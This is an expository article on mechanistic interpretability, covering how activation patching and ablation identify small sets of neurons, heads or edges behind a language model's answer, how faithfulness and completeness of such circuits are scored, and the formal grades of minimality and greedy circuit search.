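# Minimal intervention explanations of neural networks: their faithfulness and the cost of finding them

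## Components, interventions and the question being asked

A minimal intervention explanation of a neural network's answer is a small set of internal parts whose values, when overwritten, change that answer. In a 2026 example, the language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, and removing 18 of its neurons changes the answer to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" is 0.24 without those neurons, but still 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed instead.

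So the 18 neurons matter to this answer, and the random control makes general damage an unlikely cause. The demonstration comes from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) lists questions that the demonstration leaves open: whether 17 neurons, or four, would have been enough, whether a completely different four would have done the same, whether the neurons' effects add up or depend on one another, and whether the group still matters when the riddle is reworded. The essay also does not give the exact method of removal, which makes a large difference.

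### The network as a graph

Qwen3-32B is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Researchers call this list the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier position and bringing over a weighted mixture of the information there. An MLP block works on each position separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one unit of the block's intermediate layer, whose output is a single number called its activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one raw score, or logit,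 for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Every part adds its output to the same stream, so a later part's input is a sum with one term from each earlier part. A researcher can therefore change head A's term in head B's input and leave A's contribution to everything else unchanged. This link from A to B is an edge, and the model's parts and edges form a directed graph.

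Most experiments in this field use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers, each containing twelve attention heads and one MLP block. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 158 nodes in it: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the token input and the output logits. The model has 32,491 edges, and nearly all of them end in attention heads. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, which together determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them. Each of these three inputs receives one edge from the token input and one from each of the 13 nodes in every earlier layer, so a layer with k layers before it has 36 × (1 + 13k) edges running into its heads. Over the twelve layers, that makes 31,320. The remaining 1,171 edges end in the MLP blocks and the logits.

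"Component" here means any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, whether a neuron, a head, a whole block or an edge. How finely to divide the network is a modelling choice, as Khadka remarks, and it affects every claim about size, because four edges, four heads and four neurons are very different amounts of the network.

### A standard test case

Many of the experiments use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". A simple procedure solves the task by collecting the names, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

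The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so it is positive when the right name is more probable. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, a difference at which the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of sentences, but its mean probability was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other words, which the logit difference ignores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task. That figure and the 99.3% may not measure the same thing, since Wang and colleagues compared only the two names.

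### Activation patching

An intervention overwrites a component's activation partway through a run and recomputes everything downstream. In the most common form, activation patching, the new value is the same component's activation on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs.

In this example, the sentence above is the clean input and the numbers are invented. In the clean run, "Mary" has a logit of 17 and "John" 13.5, a difference of 3.5, and the researcher stores every activation. The corrupted input changes one name, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". The difference is then −3.5. For the patched run, the researcher feeds in the clean sentence again but replaces the output of one head with its value from the corrupted run. If the difference is now 1.4, the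 patch has moved it by 2.1 of the 7 points that separate the two runs, or 30%. The model still prefers "Mary", so patching this head alone does not change the answer. If patching a second head as well brings the difference to −0.3, the model prefers "John" and the answer changes.

Noising writes corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the model needs the component. Denoising writes clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. The results can disagree. Suppose heads A and B each carry the name, and the model needs only one of them. Noising A alone then changes nothing, because B still supplies the name, while denoising A alone restores the answer. If the later layers need both heads, noising A breaks the answer and denoising A alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one test could easily conclude that the network doesn't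 use A when it does.

The choice of corrupted input also matters. Swapping the name, as Khadka does, gives the model evidence for a rival answer. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the clue without favoring either "Mary" or "John".

### Ablation

Many interventions, called ablations, aim only to remove a component's signal. Zero ablation replaces the component's value with zero, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on an unrelated input.

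Setting a component's output to zero is often a poor way to remove it. Later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, and a zero then puts them in a state they never normally meet. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, possibly for this reason, and replaced outputs with their mean over a reference set instead. A mean removes what varies across the reference set (which name a head is passing on) and preserves what is constant (that it is passing on a name at all), so the choice of reference set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name sentences because a name occurs twice in every ordinary IOI sentence, and a mean over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

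Yavuz shows that different interventions on the same neurons can give very different results. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer in questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those activations hardly varied between questions (by about 0.12, around a typical size of 2.53). The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and nothing in the results suggests that the signal was related to particular capitals. Zeroing and random controls alone would have led to the neurons being reported as "capital city neurons".

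### Where the method comes from

Makou and colleagues trace activation patching to two earlier works. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This statistical method estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, which in a network can be a neuron or a head. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored the clean internal states piece by piece to see which ones let the model recall the fact again.

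Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues added path patching in their IOI study. This method overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes to a chosen receiver, which separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They worked backwards from the logits. Patching three late heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output, greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching two other heads had the opposite effect, because those heads suppress the copied name. They then traced the copying heads' inputs to heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and traced those heads' inputs to heads that detect the repetition. The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. One class contains backup heads, which seem unimportant in an intact model because they take over the copying only when the regular copying heads are ablated. Automated searches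 have since replaced much of this manual work.

### Superposition

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but a network's concepts need not line up with them. An article on Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts from the hypothesis that networks represent concepts, or features, as directions in the space of activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. If each neuron holds one feature, the plane has room for two features, one along each axis. It can instead hold five, represented by arrows from the origin spaced 72 degrees apart, with none lying on an axis. A measurement along one arrow then also picks up about 31% of whatever is on the next one, which is tolerable as long as few features are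 active at once. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the horizontal part of all five arrows, so ablating a single neuron disturbs every feature.

How often this happens in large models is disputed. Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Even if both are right, a few neurons may not explain an answer, because many neurons can share the same job. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model misstated a fact.

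The counts vary with the behaviour and the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, could control a model's choice in subject–verb agreement with about 100 neurons. On general text, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each dense family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell with model size, in Gemma 3 from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons kept per token rose, about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest. These last two studies measured prediction on general text, so they bear only indirectly on single answers, but they give little reason to expect explanations to shrink as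 models grow.

### Breaking an answer and keeping it

"Which components explain this answer?" can be a request for the smallest breaking set or the smallest circuit. A breaking set is any set of components that breaks the answer when changed while the rest of the network runs normally. A circuit, or sufficient set, is any set that keeps the answer when everything outside it is disabled. The 18 *Lion King* neurons are a breaking set, but they should not be expected to produce "Scar" with the rest of Qwen3-32B switched off.

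If the intervention and the pass mark are the same, a set is a circuit exactly when the components outside it do not form a breaking set. The smallest circuit can still be larger or smaller than the smallest breaking set. If either head A or head B is enough on its own, the smallest circuit has one head and the smallest breaking set has two. If the network needs both heads, the smallest circuit has two and the smallest breaking set has one. Adding backups to a network therefore makes its answers harder to break without enlarging the smallest circuit.

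A small breaking set may explain little, as the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small show. In early tests on IOI, Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well after they knocked out any single block except the first. The first block alone is therefore a candidate for a very small breaking set, but much of the network depends on it because it comes first, and knocking it out doesn't show how the model picks out "Mary". Knocking out all the later blocks together made the model unable to do the task.

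The same tests qualify the 26-head circuit. A circuit called "smallest" is always smallest relative to the components that the researcher was prepared to disable, and Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads. They left all twelve MLP blocks running, so the heads keep the answer with the help of blocks that the count excludes.

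## What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

Wang and colleagues scored their 26-head circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average and measuring the logit difference that remained, which was 87% of the full model's. The same circuit could score differently with other inputs, replacement values or output measures, and whether 87% is good enough depends on how large a shortfall the researcher will tolerate. An explanation is therefore faithful only relative to a test that specifies these four things.

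### Formulas for faithfulness

Many studies now compare the circuit with a baseline run in which every component is ablated. Arora and colleagues use the formula

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the average of some score, such as the logit difference. For m(circuit), the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and for m(nothing), everything. If the replacement values come from a corrupted input, ablating everything simply reproduces the corrupted run, and the formula becomes patched minus corrupted, over clean minus corrupted. In the earlier example the clean sentence scored 3.5 and the corrupted one −3.5. A circuit that scores 2.8 with corrupted values everywhere else is then 6.3/7, or 90%, faithful. The 87% for IOI has no such baseline. It is the circuit's score divided by the model's, and by that rule the same circuit would get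 80%.

Scores can also exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. A circuit can score above 100% if it omits components that work against the answer, such as the IOI heads that suppress the copied name, so a higher score isn't always better.

The logit difference covers only two words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution P with the circuit's distribution Q:

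KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over every token t.

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives them 3.5% and 0.1% and spreads the rest over the other words in the model's proportions. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by logit difference. But the KL divergence is about 1.0, because the two names' combined probability falls from 50.4% in the model to 3.6% in the circuit. The right measure depends on whether the explanation concerns the choice between the names or the whole prediction.

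### What an average can hide

Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit scores 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 4, so the circuit is 100% faithful if we compare averages, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the absolute difference on each prompt reveals the mismatch, because the result is 4, as large as the model's score.

When clean scores differ between prompts, the order of the arithmetic also matters. With clean scores of 1 and 7 and circuit scores of 3 and 5, dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages (300% and 71%) gives 186%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this effect in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher figure. Scores also varied widely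 between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the clean score in the denominator is close to zero.

### Completeness

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses. To check for this, Arora and colleagues ablate the circuit itself and put the score of what remains into the same formula. The ideal value is 0, meaning that the rest of the network does no better than a fully ablated one. Wang and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the circuit C and the model M should respond alike to further damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

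|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small,

where F is the score.

Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give an example of a model with a backup node. Node A does half of a task. Node B1 does the other half, and B2 takes over if B1 fails. The circuit {A, B1} gets the full score of 1, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing B1 lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's at 1, so the circuit fails Wang and colleagues' condition. It also fails the simpler check, because the model still scores 0.5 through B2 when A and B1 are removed. Only the circuit with all three nodes passes. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still lack a backup node, and a completeness test detects the omission only if it includes the right subset. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes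 of heads, and subsets found by a greedy search.

A circuit can fail the completeness test even when nothing is missing from it. In another of Niels and Iván's examples, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit made of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers and fails the test, but it passes once the +1 node is removed. It fails because K may be empty, and the completeness condition is then the same as faithfulness.

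### The same circuit under different ablations

Constant components like these also make the result depend on the replacement value. Zeroing one of them upsets the sum, while resampling it from another input changes nothing. Miller and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output, one edge or an entire path
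- which value to write in
- whether to intervene at all token positions or only at those named in the circuit
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They then rescored three published circuits. The IOI circuit's published score was 87%, but it scored close to 150% when they ablated the edges outside it instead of whole heads. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered scores. Scores rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

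The second circuit, in a four-layer model, performs the Docstring task, which is to complete parameter names in the documentation of Python functions. In the original test, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Miller and colleagues got much lower scores when they restricted the circuit to the token positions its discoverers had named, which suggests that the circuit was also using other positions. For edges, mean ablation gave far better results than resampling.

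The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its discoverers tested it with mean ablation. With resampling instead, its accuracy fell to 0%. The resampled values always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the whole network was ablated, accuracy was about 33% with means, which is chance, and 0% with resampling. The discoverers were trying to locate where recall happens, not to isolate a full circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

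Miller and colleagues argue that no one can say which of these scores is correct without specifying the ablation. They show this on a small transformer whose correct circuit is known because a compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short program. In this model, the edge from the input to an attention head matters only because it gives the head each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and makes the edge unnecessary, while zeroing destroys it and makes the edge essential. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit needed under zeroing as the truth and used it to grade search algorithms that relied on resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and had every algorithm search over edges, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

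*Circuit Condensation* (2026) later found larger reversals among Docstring circuits selected with values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, though another in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the choice of replacement values seems to grow with the share of edges ablated. This is a particular problem for minimal explanations, because a smaller circuit leaves more of the network running on replacement values.

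Conclusions drawn from circuits can also disappear when the ablation method changes. Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. It also matters whether scoring is by edge or by source component, as a later section describes.

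A contrast between prompts can also hide part of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives the example of paired programming prompts that share a variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so it does not test the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, such patching easily gave good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and the researchers used mean ablation instead.

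### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Preservation requires that the circuit and the full model be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. Localisation requires that knocking out the circuit leave a network whose scores are statistically independent of the full model's. Minimality requires that each edge in the circuit matter more than a presumably useless edge. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one edge from each path. A circuit edge fails if its effect does not exceed those of 90% of these random edges.

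They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models: IOI, Docstring, Induction and Greater-Than. The Induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a repeated sequence, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The Greater-Than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

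| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass (but see below) |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The paper contradicts itself on Docstring. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones and counts the circuit as a failure.

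The preservation test is both too harsh and too lenient. It counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower fails, while the circuit that scored 8 and 0 where the model scored 4 and 4 would pass. Still, the four circuits from trained models failed by a wide margin, outscoring the model on only 3% (Induction) to 24% (IOI) of inputs. Passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the preservation or localisation test when the data give no significant evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real failure.

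The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits of up to 90% of the model's size. But removing about 20% of the IOI edges and 50% of the Greater-Than edges had little effect on faithfulness. Knockouts alone were a poor test of a circuit. When knockouts used values from corrupted inputs, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros.

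### A control for content

Beating random components is a weak test of faithfulness, as Yavuz's study of capital cities shows. Given three worked examples, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz searched two layers for neurons that reduced the margin when zeroed, where the margin is the right option's logit minus the wrong one's. Yavuz then zeroed a group of 12, made up of the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six by a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

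The 27% cut in the margin was too small to change the answer, but by the usual standards the result was excellent. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to their combined effect. The pattern held on rephrased questions, and on ten new questions the same neurons cut the margin by 24%. One neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options.

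Only the values from other capital questions revealed that the group's signal is nearly constant, because substituting them had almost no effect. These results are also evidence against the idea that the neurons carry the correct letter, A or B. If they did, values from a question with the opposite letter should have pushed the model towards the wrong option, but they changed the margin by only about 1%, and in the other direction. The signal may be related to the question format, but Yavuz did not test this.

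The appropriate control uses inputs of the same form but different content. Comparing the group with random neurons tests whether it matters more than others, while substituting values from matched inputs tests whether the information in the group that varies between inputs matters. A group can also pass this control. Yavuz repeated it in Qwen3-1.7B with two-step riddles like the *Lion King* one, using a new group of neurons for each riddle. Replacing the neurons' values with those from another riddle reduced the margin by 1.37 times its original size, about as much as setting them to zero did (1.31 times), so these neurons do carry information that differs between riddles.

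Even then, the specific content of the patched-in values may account for only part of an effect. For another set of groups, Yavuz patched in values from a question about the riddle's first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), and the margin typically fell by 1.52 times its original size. Values from an unrelated riddle still reduced it by 0.85 times its original size, so more than half of the effect may come from general disruption.

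### Statistical certificates

All these scores are averages over a limited number of runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers certificates that remain valid even if a researcher watches the average as runs come in and stops when it looks good. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, then repeatedly draws one of each, runs the network and records a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is the normalised formula from above, computed for each pair of prompts, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The certificate is a bound on the mean of this score over the declared distributions.

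If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed mean with half-width

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

which misses the true mean with probability at most δ. For 2,000 runs and δ = 5%, that is ±0.03. Checking repeatedly breaks the guarantee, because every look is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee therefore spreads the 5% over all possible stopping points, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth, and these shares add up to exactly δ. The half-width at 2,000 runs grows to 0.07, but the guarantee now holds whenever the researcher stops. A more elaborate method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduces it to about 0.005.

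Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. All recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour. With the more elaborate method, certifying a mean of at least 0.95 took 357 runs for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head one.

Three heads were enough here, whereas Wang and colleagues needed 26, because the experiment patched clean values into a corrupted run. The three heads copy the name to the output, and their clean values already contain the earlier heads' results. As Miller and colleagues point out, patching in this direction lets the clean signal flow through edges outside the circuit. The certificate therefore supports the claim that restoring these three heads restores the answer, but not that they could produce the answer with the rest of the network disabled.

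Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 has its own effect. If the corrupted score is 0, the circuit that scored 8 and 0 against the model's 4 and 4 now gets 1 and 0, a mean of 50%. The overshoot no longer makes up for the failure, but it counts as a perfect score. And because the bound applies to a mean, a certified 0.95 still allows complete failure in up to 5% of cases. (Proofs that hold for every input in a continuous range, which the next section covers, give a stronger kind of guarantee.)

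Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the declared distributions. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compressed a layer to half its units and checked whether the compressed network responded to interventions as the original did. Agreement was 98.4% when each unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, and 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that a certificate cannot establish that the chosen metric or the explanation itself captures the network's causal structure.

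### Activations that never occur together

A more basic objection to nearly every experiment in this section is that replacing part of a network's activations can produce a combination that no input would produce. In the IOI test, 26 heads process a sentence about Mary and John while all the other heads output averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The model's behaviour in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

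Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove geometrically that this can happen even when each individual value is ordinary. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. With enough patches, the same thing happens for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in real models for three common kinds of intervention.

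A departure from natural activations is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the answer may then change as predicted for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations did not help identify those interventions, and on a task about gendered pronouns, both did worse than chance in every model.

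It is less clear how often this happens in models where no one planted it. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But their detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal, as in the disc example. The risk is greater when a researcher optimises the direction of a patch, which the later section on distributed representations discusses.

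The usual reply is that a component's effect is always a difference between two values, so any causal test needs a contrast, and researchers should state which one they use. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for one who takes that behavior as given. *Circuit Condensation* states its replacement values and adds that its edge counts don't imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

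This answers the complaint that faithfulness scores are ambiguous, but it leaves the mixed state as unnatural as before. Repeating a test with other replacement values helps somewhat, since a result that holds across several values is harder to attribute to any one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) first runs its main experiments with zeros as the replacement values, then repeats them with means.

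## Four meanings of "minimal" and what each guarantees

Once a researcher has chosen a test of faithfulness and a pass mark, every set of components either passes or fails. The whole network always passes, because it matches itself, and many smaller sets usually pass too. Researchers prefer small sets, which are easier to understand, and often call the circuit they choose minimal. But the word has several meanings, and a circuit can be minimal in the weakest sense even if most of its parts are useless.

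Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades that apply to any yes-or-no test. A circuit that passes the test is

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail
- locally minimal if the removal of any single component makes it fail
- subset-minimal if the removal of any group of components makes it fail, so that no smaller circuit inside it passes
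- cardinally minimal if no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer components.

"Removal" stands for whatever ablation the test prescribes. Each grade implies the ones listed before it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proposed quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* because quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. Finding the smallest circuit, by contrast, is NP-hard, as the next section explains. But some faithful circuits are not quasi-minimal. If heads A and B are each enough on their own, the circuit {A, B} has no component whose removal makes it fail.

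### Six components joined by XOR

Hadad and colleagues separate the grades with a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2.

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. A value XORed with itself therefore gives 0, and a value XORed with 0 stays the same. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. v2 and v3 cancel, v4 and v5 cancel, and v6 is always 0, so the output equals v1, which is x2. Removing a component means setting it to zero, and a circuit passes if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

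The component v1 passes on its own. So does v2 together with v4, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and v3 can stand in for v2, or v5 for v4. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 pass:

| Grade | How many | Which circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | the eight locally minimal ones, each with or without v6 |
| Locally minimal | 8 | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} and the five subset-minimal ones |
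| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} and {v1} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. It outputs 0 if v1 is removed and x1 ⊕ x2 if only v2 or only v3 is removed, so removing any one of the three breaks it. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which passes. The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal but twice as large as the smallest circuit.

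Hadad and colleagues present {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. Only the circuits that include the idle v6 are quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

### Minimality in the IOI study

Wang and colleagues used "minimal" in another sense for their IOI circuit. For each component v, there must be some set K of other circuit components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. They chose this condition so that a circuit could include backup components. A circuit of two interchangeable heads meets it, since each head matters once the other is removed, but that circuit isn't even quasi-minimal.

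Niels and Iván show that a minimal circuit can also contain useless parts. In their example, node A does the whole task and sits next to two constant nodes, +1 and −1. The circuit of all three nodes counts as minimal. It is also locally minimal, because removing either constant alone changes the sum. If a researcher merges the two constants into one node, which always outputs 0, the same circuit is no longer minimal by either definition. Dividing a network more finely can therefore make a circuit with useless parts count as minimal, without changing what the network computes.

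All four grades describe only the circuit, not the rest of the network. The full network can perform just as well without a component that is indispensable to a subset-minimal circuit, because a backup outside the circuit takes over.

### Removing components one at a time

The obvious way to find a small circuit is greedy removal:

1. Start with the whole network and put its components in a fixed order.
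2. Take the next component and test the circuit without it.
3. If the circuit still passes, discard the component for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after the last component.

This takes one test per component, and the result always passes, but it may not be locally minimal. Suppose that node b would spoil the answer if node a did not block it. The search tests a first and keeps it, because b spoils the answer without it. It then tests b and discards it. Now a could be discarded too, since it has nothing left to block, but the search does not test it again. A more thorough version catches such cases by repeating the whole pass until it can discard nothing more.

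A version that uses binary search takes much less compute. The test passes with no components removed and fails with all of them removed, so somewhere along the order, removing one more component turns a pass into a failure. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point. The circuit that remains just before that removal fails without that component, but the search doesn't guarantee that the circuit's other components matter.

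| Procedure | Tests for n components | n = 72 | n = 32,491 | Guarantee for any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 7 | 15 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | 72 | 32,491 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
| Repeated passes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | about 528 million | locally minimal |

The larger n is the number of edges in GPT-2 small, and the smaller n is the number of components in an image network discussed below.

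None of the three procedures reliably finds a subset-minimal circuit. In the XOR network, a greedy pass that starts from v6 removes v6 and keeps the other five components, because removing any one of them changes the output. Repeating the pass doesn't help, although removing v2 and v3 together, and then v4 and v5 together, would reduce the circuit to v1. Binary search in the same order removes v6, v5 and v4 in a single step and ends at {v1, v2, v3} after two tests, but if it starts from v1 instead, it removes nothing.

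Greedy removal can also stall on networks that don't compute XOR. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The third term alone gives the right output, but removing just one of the first two changes the output because they no longer cancel. A network with m such cancelling pairs has 2m + 1 terms, and greedy removal keeps all of them, so its result can be larger than the smallest circuit by any factor. Trained networks have opposing parts too, such as the IOI heads that copy the right name and those that suppress it. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, a well-known search program that also removes components one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts.

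### When greedy removal is enough

A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR test isn't monotonic, since {v1} passes, {v1, v2} fails and {v1, v2, v3} passes again.

Greedy removal can't stall in this way when the test is monotonic. If a circuit still passes without a group of components, putting back all but one of them can't make it fail, so that one could have been removed alone. If no single component can be removed, then no group can be either, so local minimality is equivalent to subset-minimality. One greedy pass of n tests is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit, because a component that couldn't be removed early in the search, when more of the network was still in place, can't be removed later either.

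Many ordinary tests are not monotonic. For example, if a circuit's logit difference must be within 10% of the model's, adding a head that suppresses the correct name can make a passing circuit fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a stricter kind of test, which requires the circuit to stay within a tolerance of the model for every input in a region, whatever values the components outside the circuit take from a second region of inputs. They assume that the second region contains the first. They also assume that if some components take certain values on one input, and other components take certain values on another, then some input in the second region produces all of those values together.

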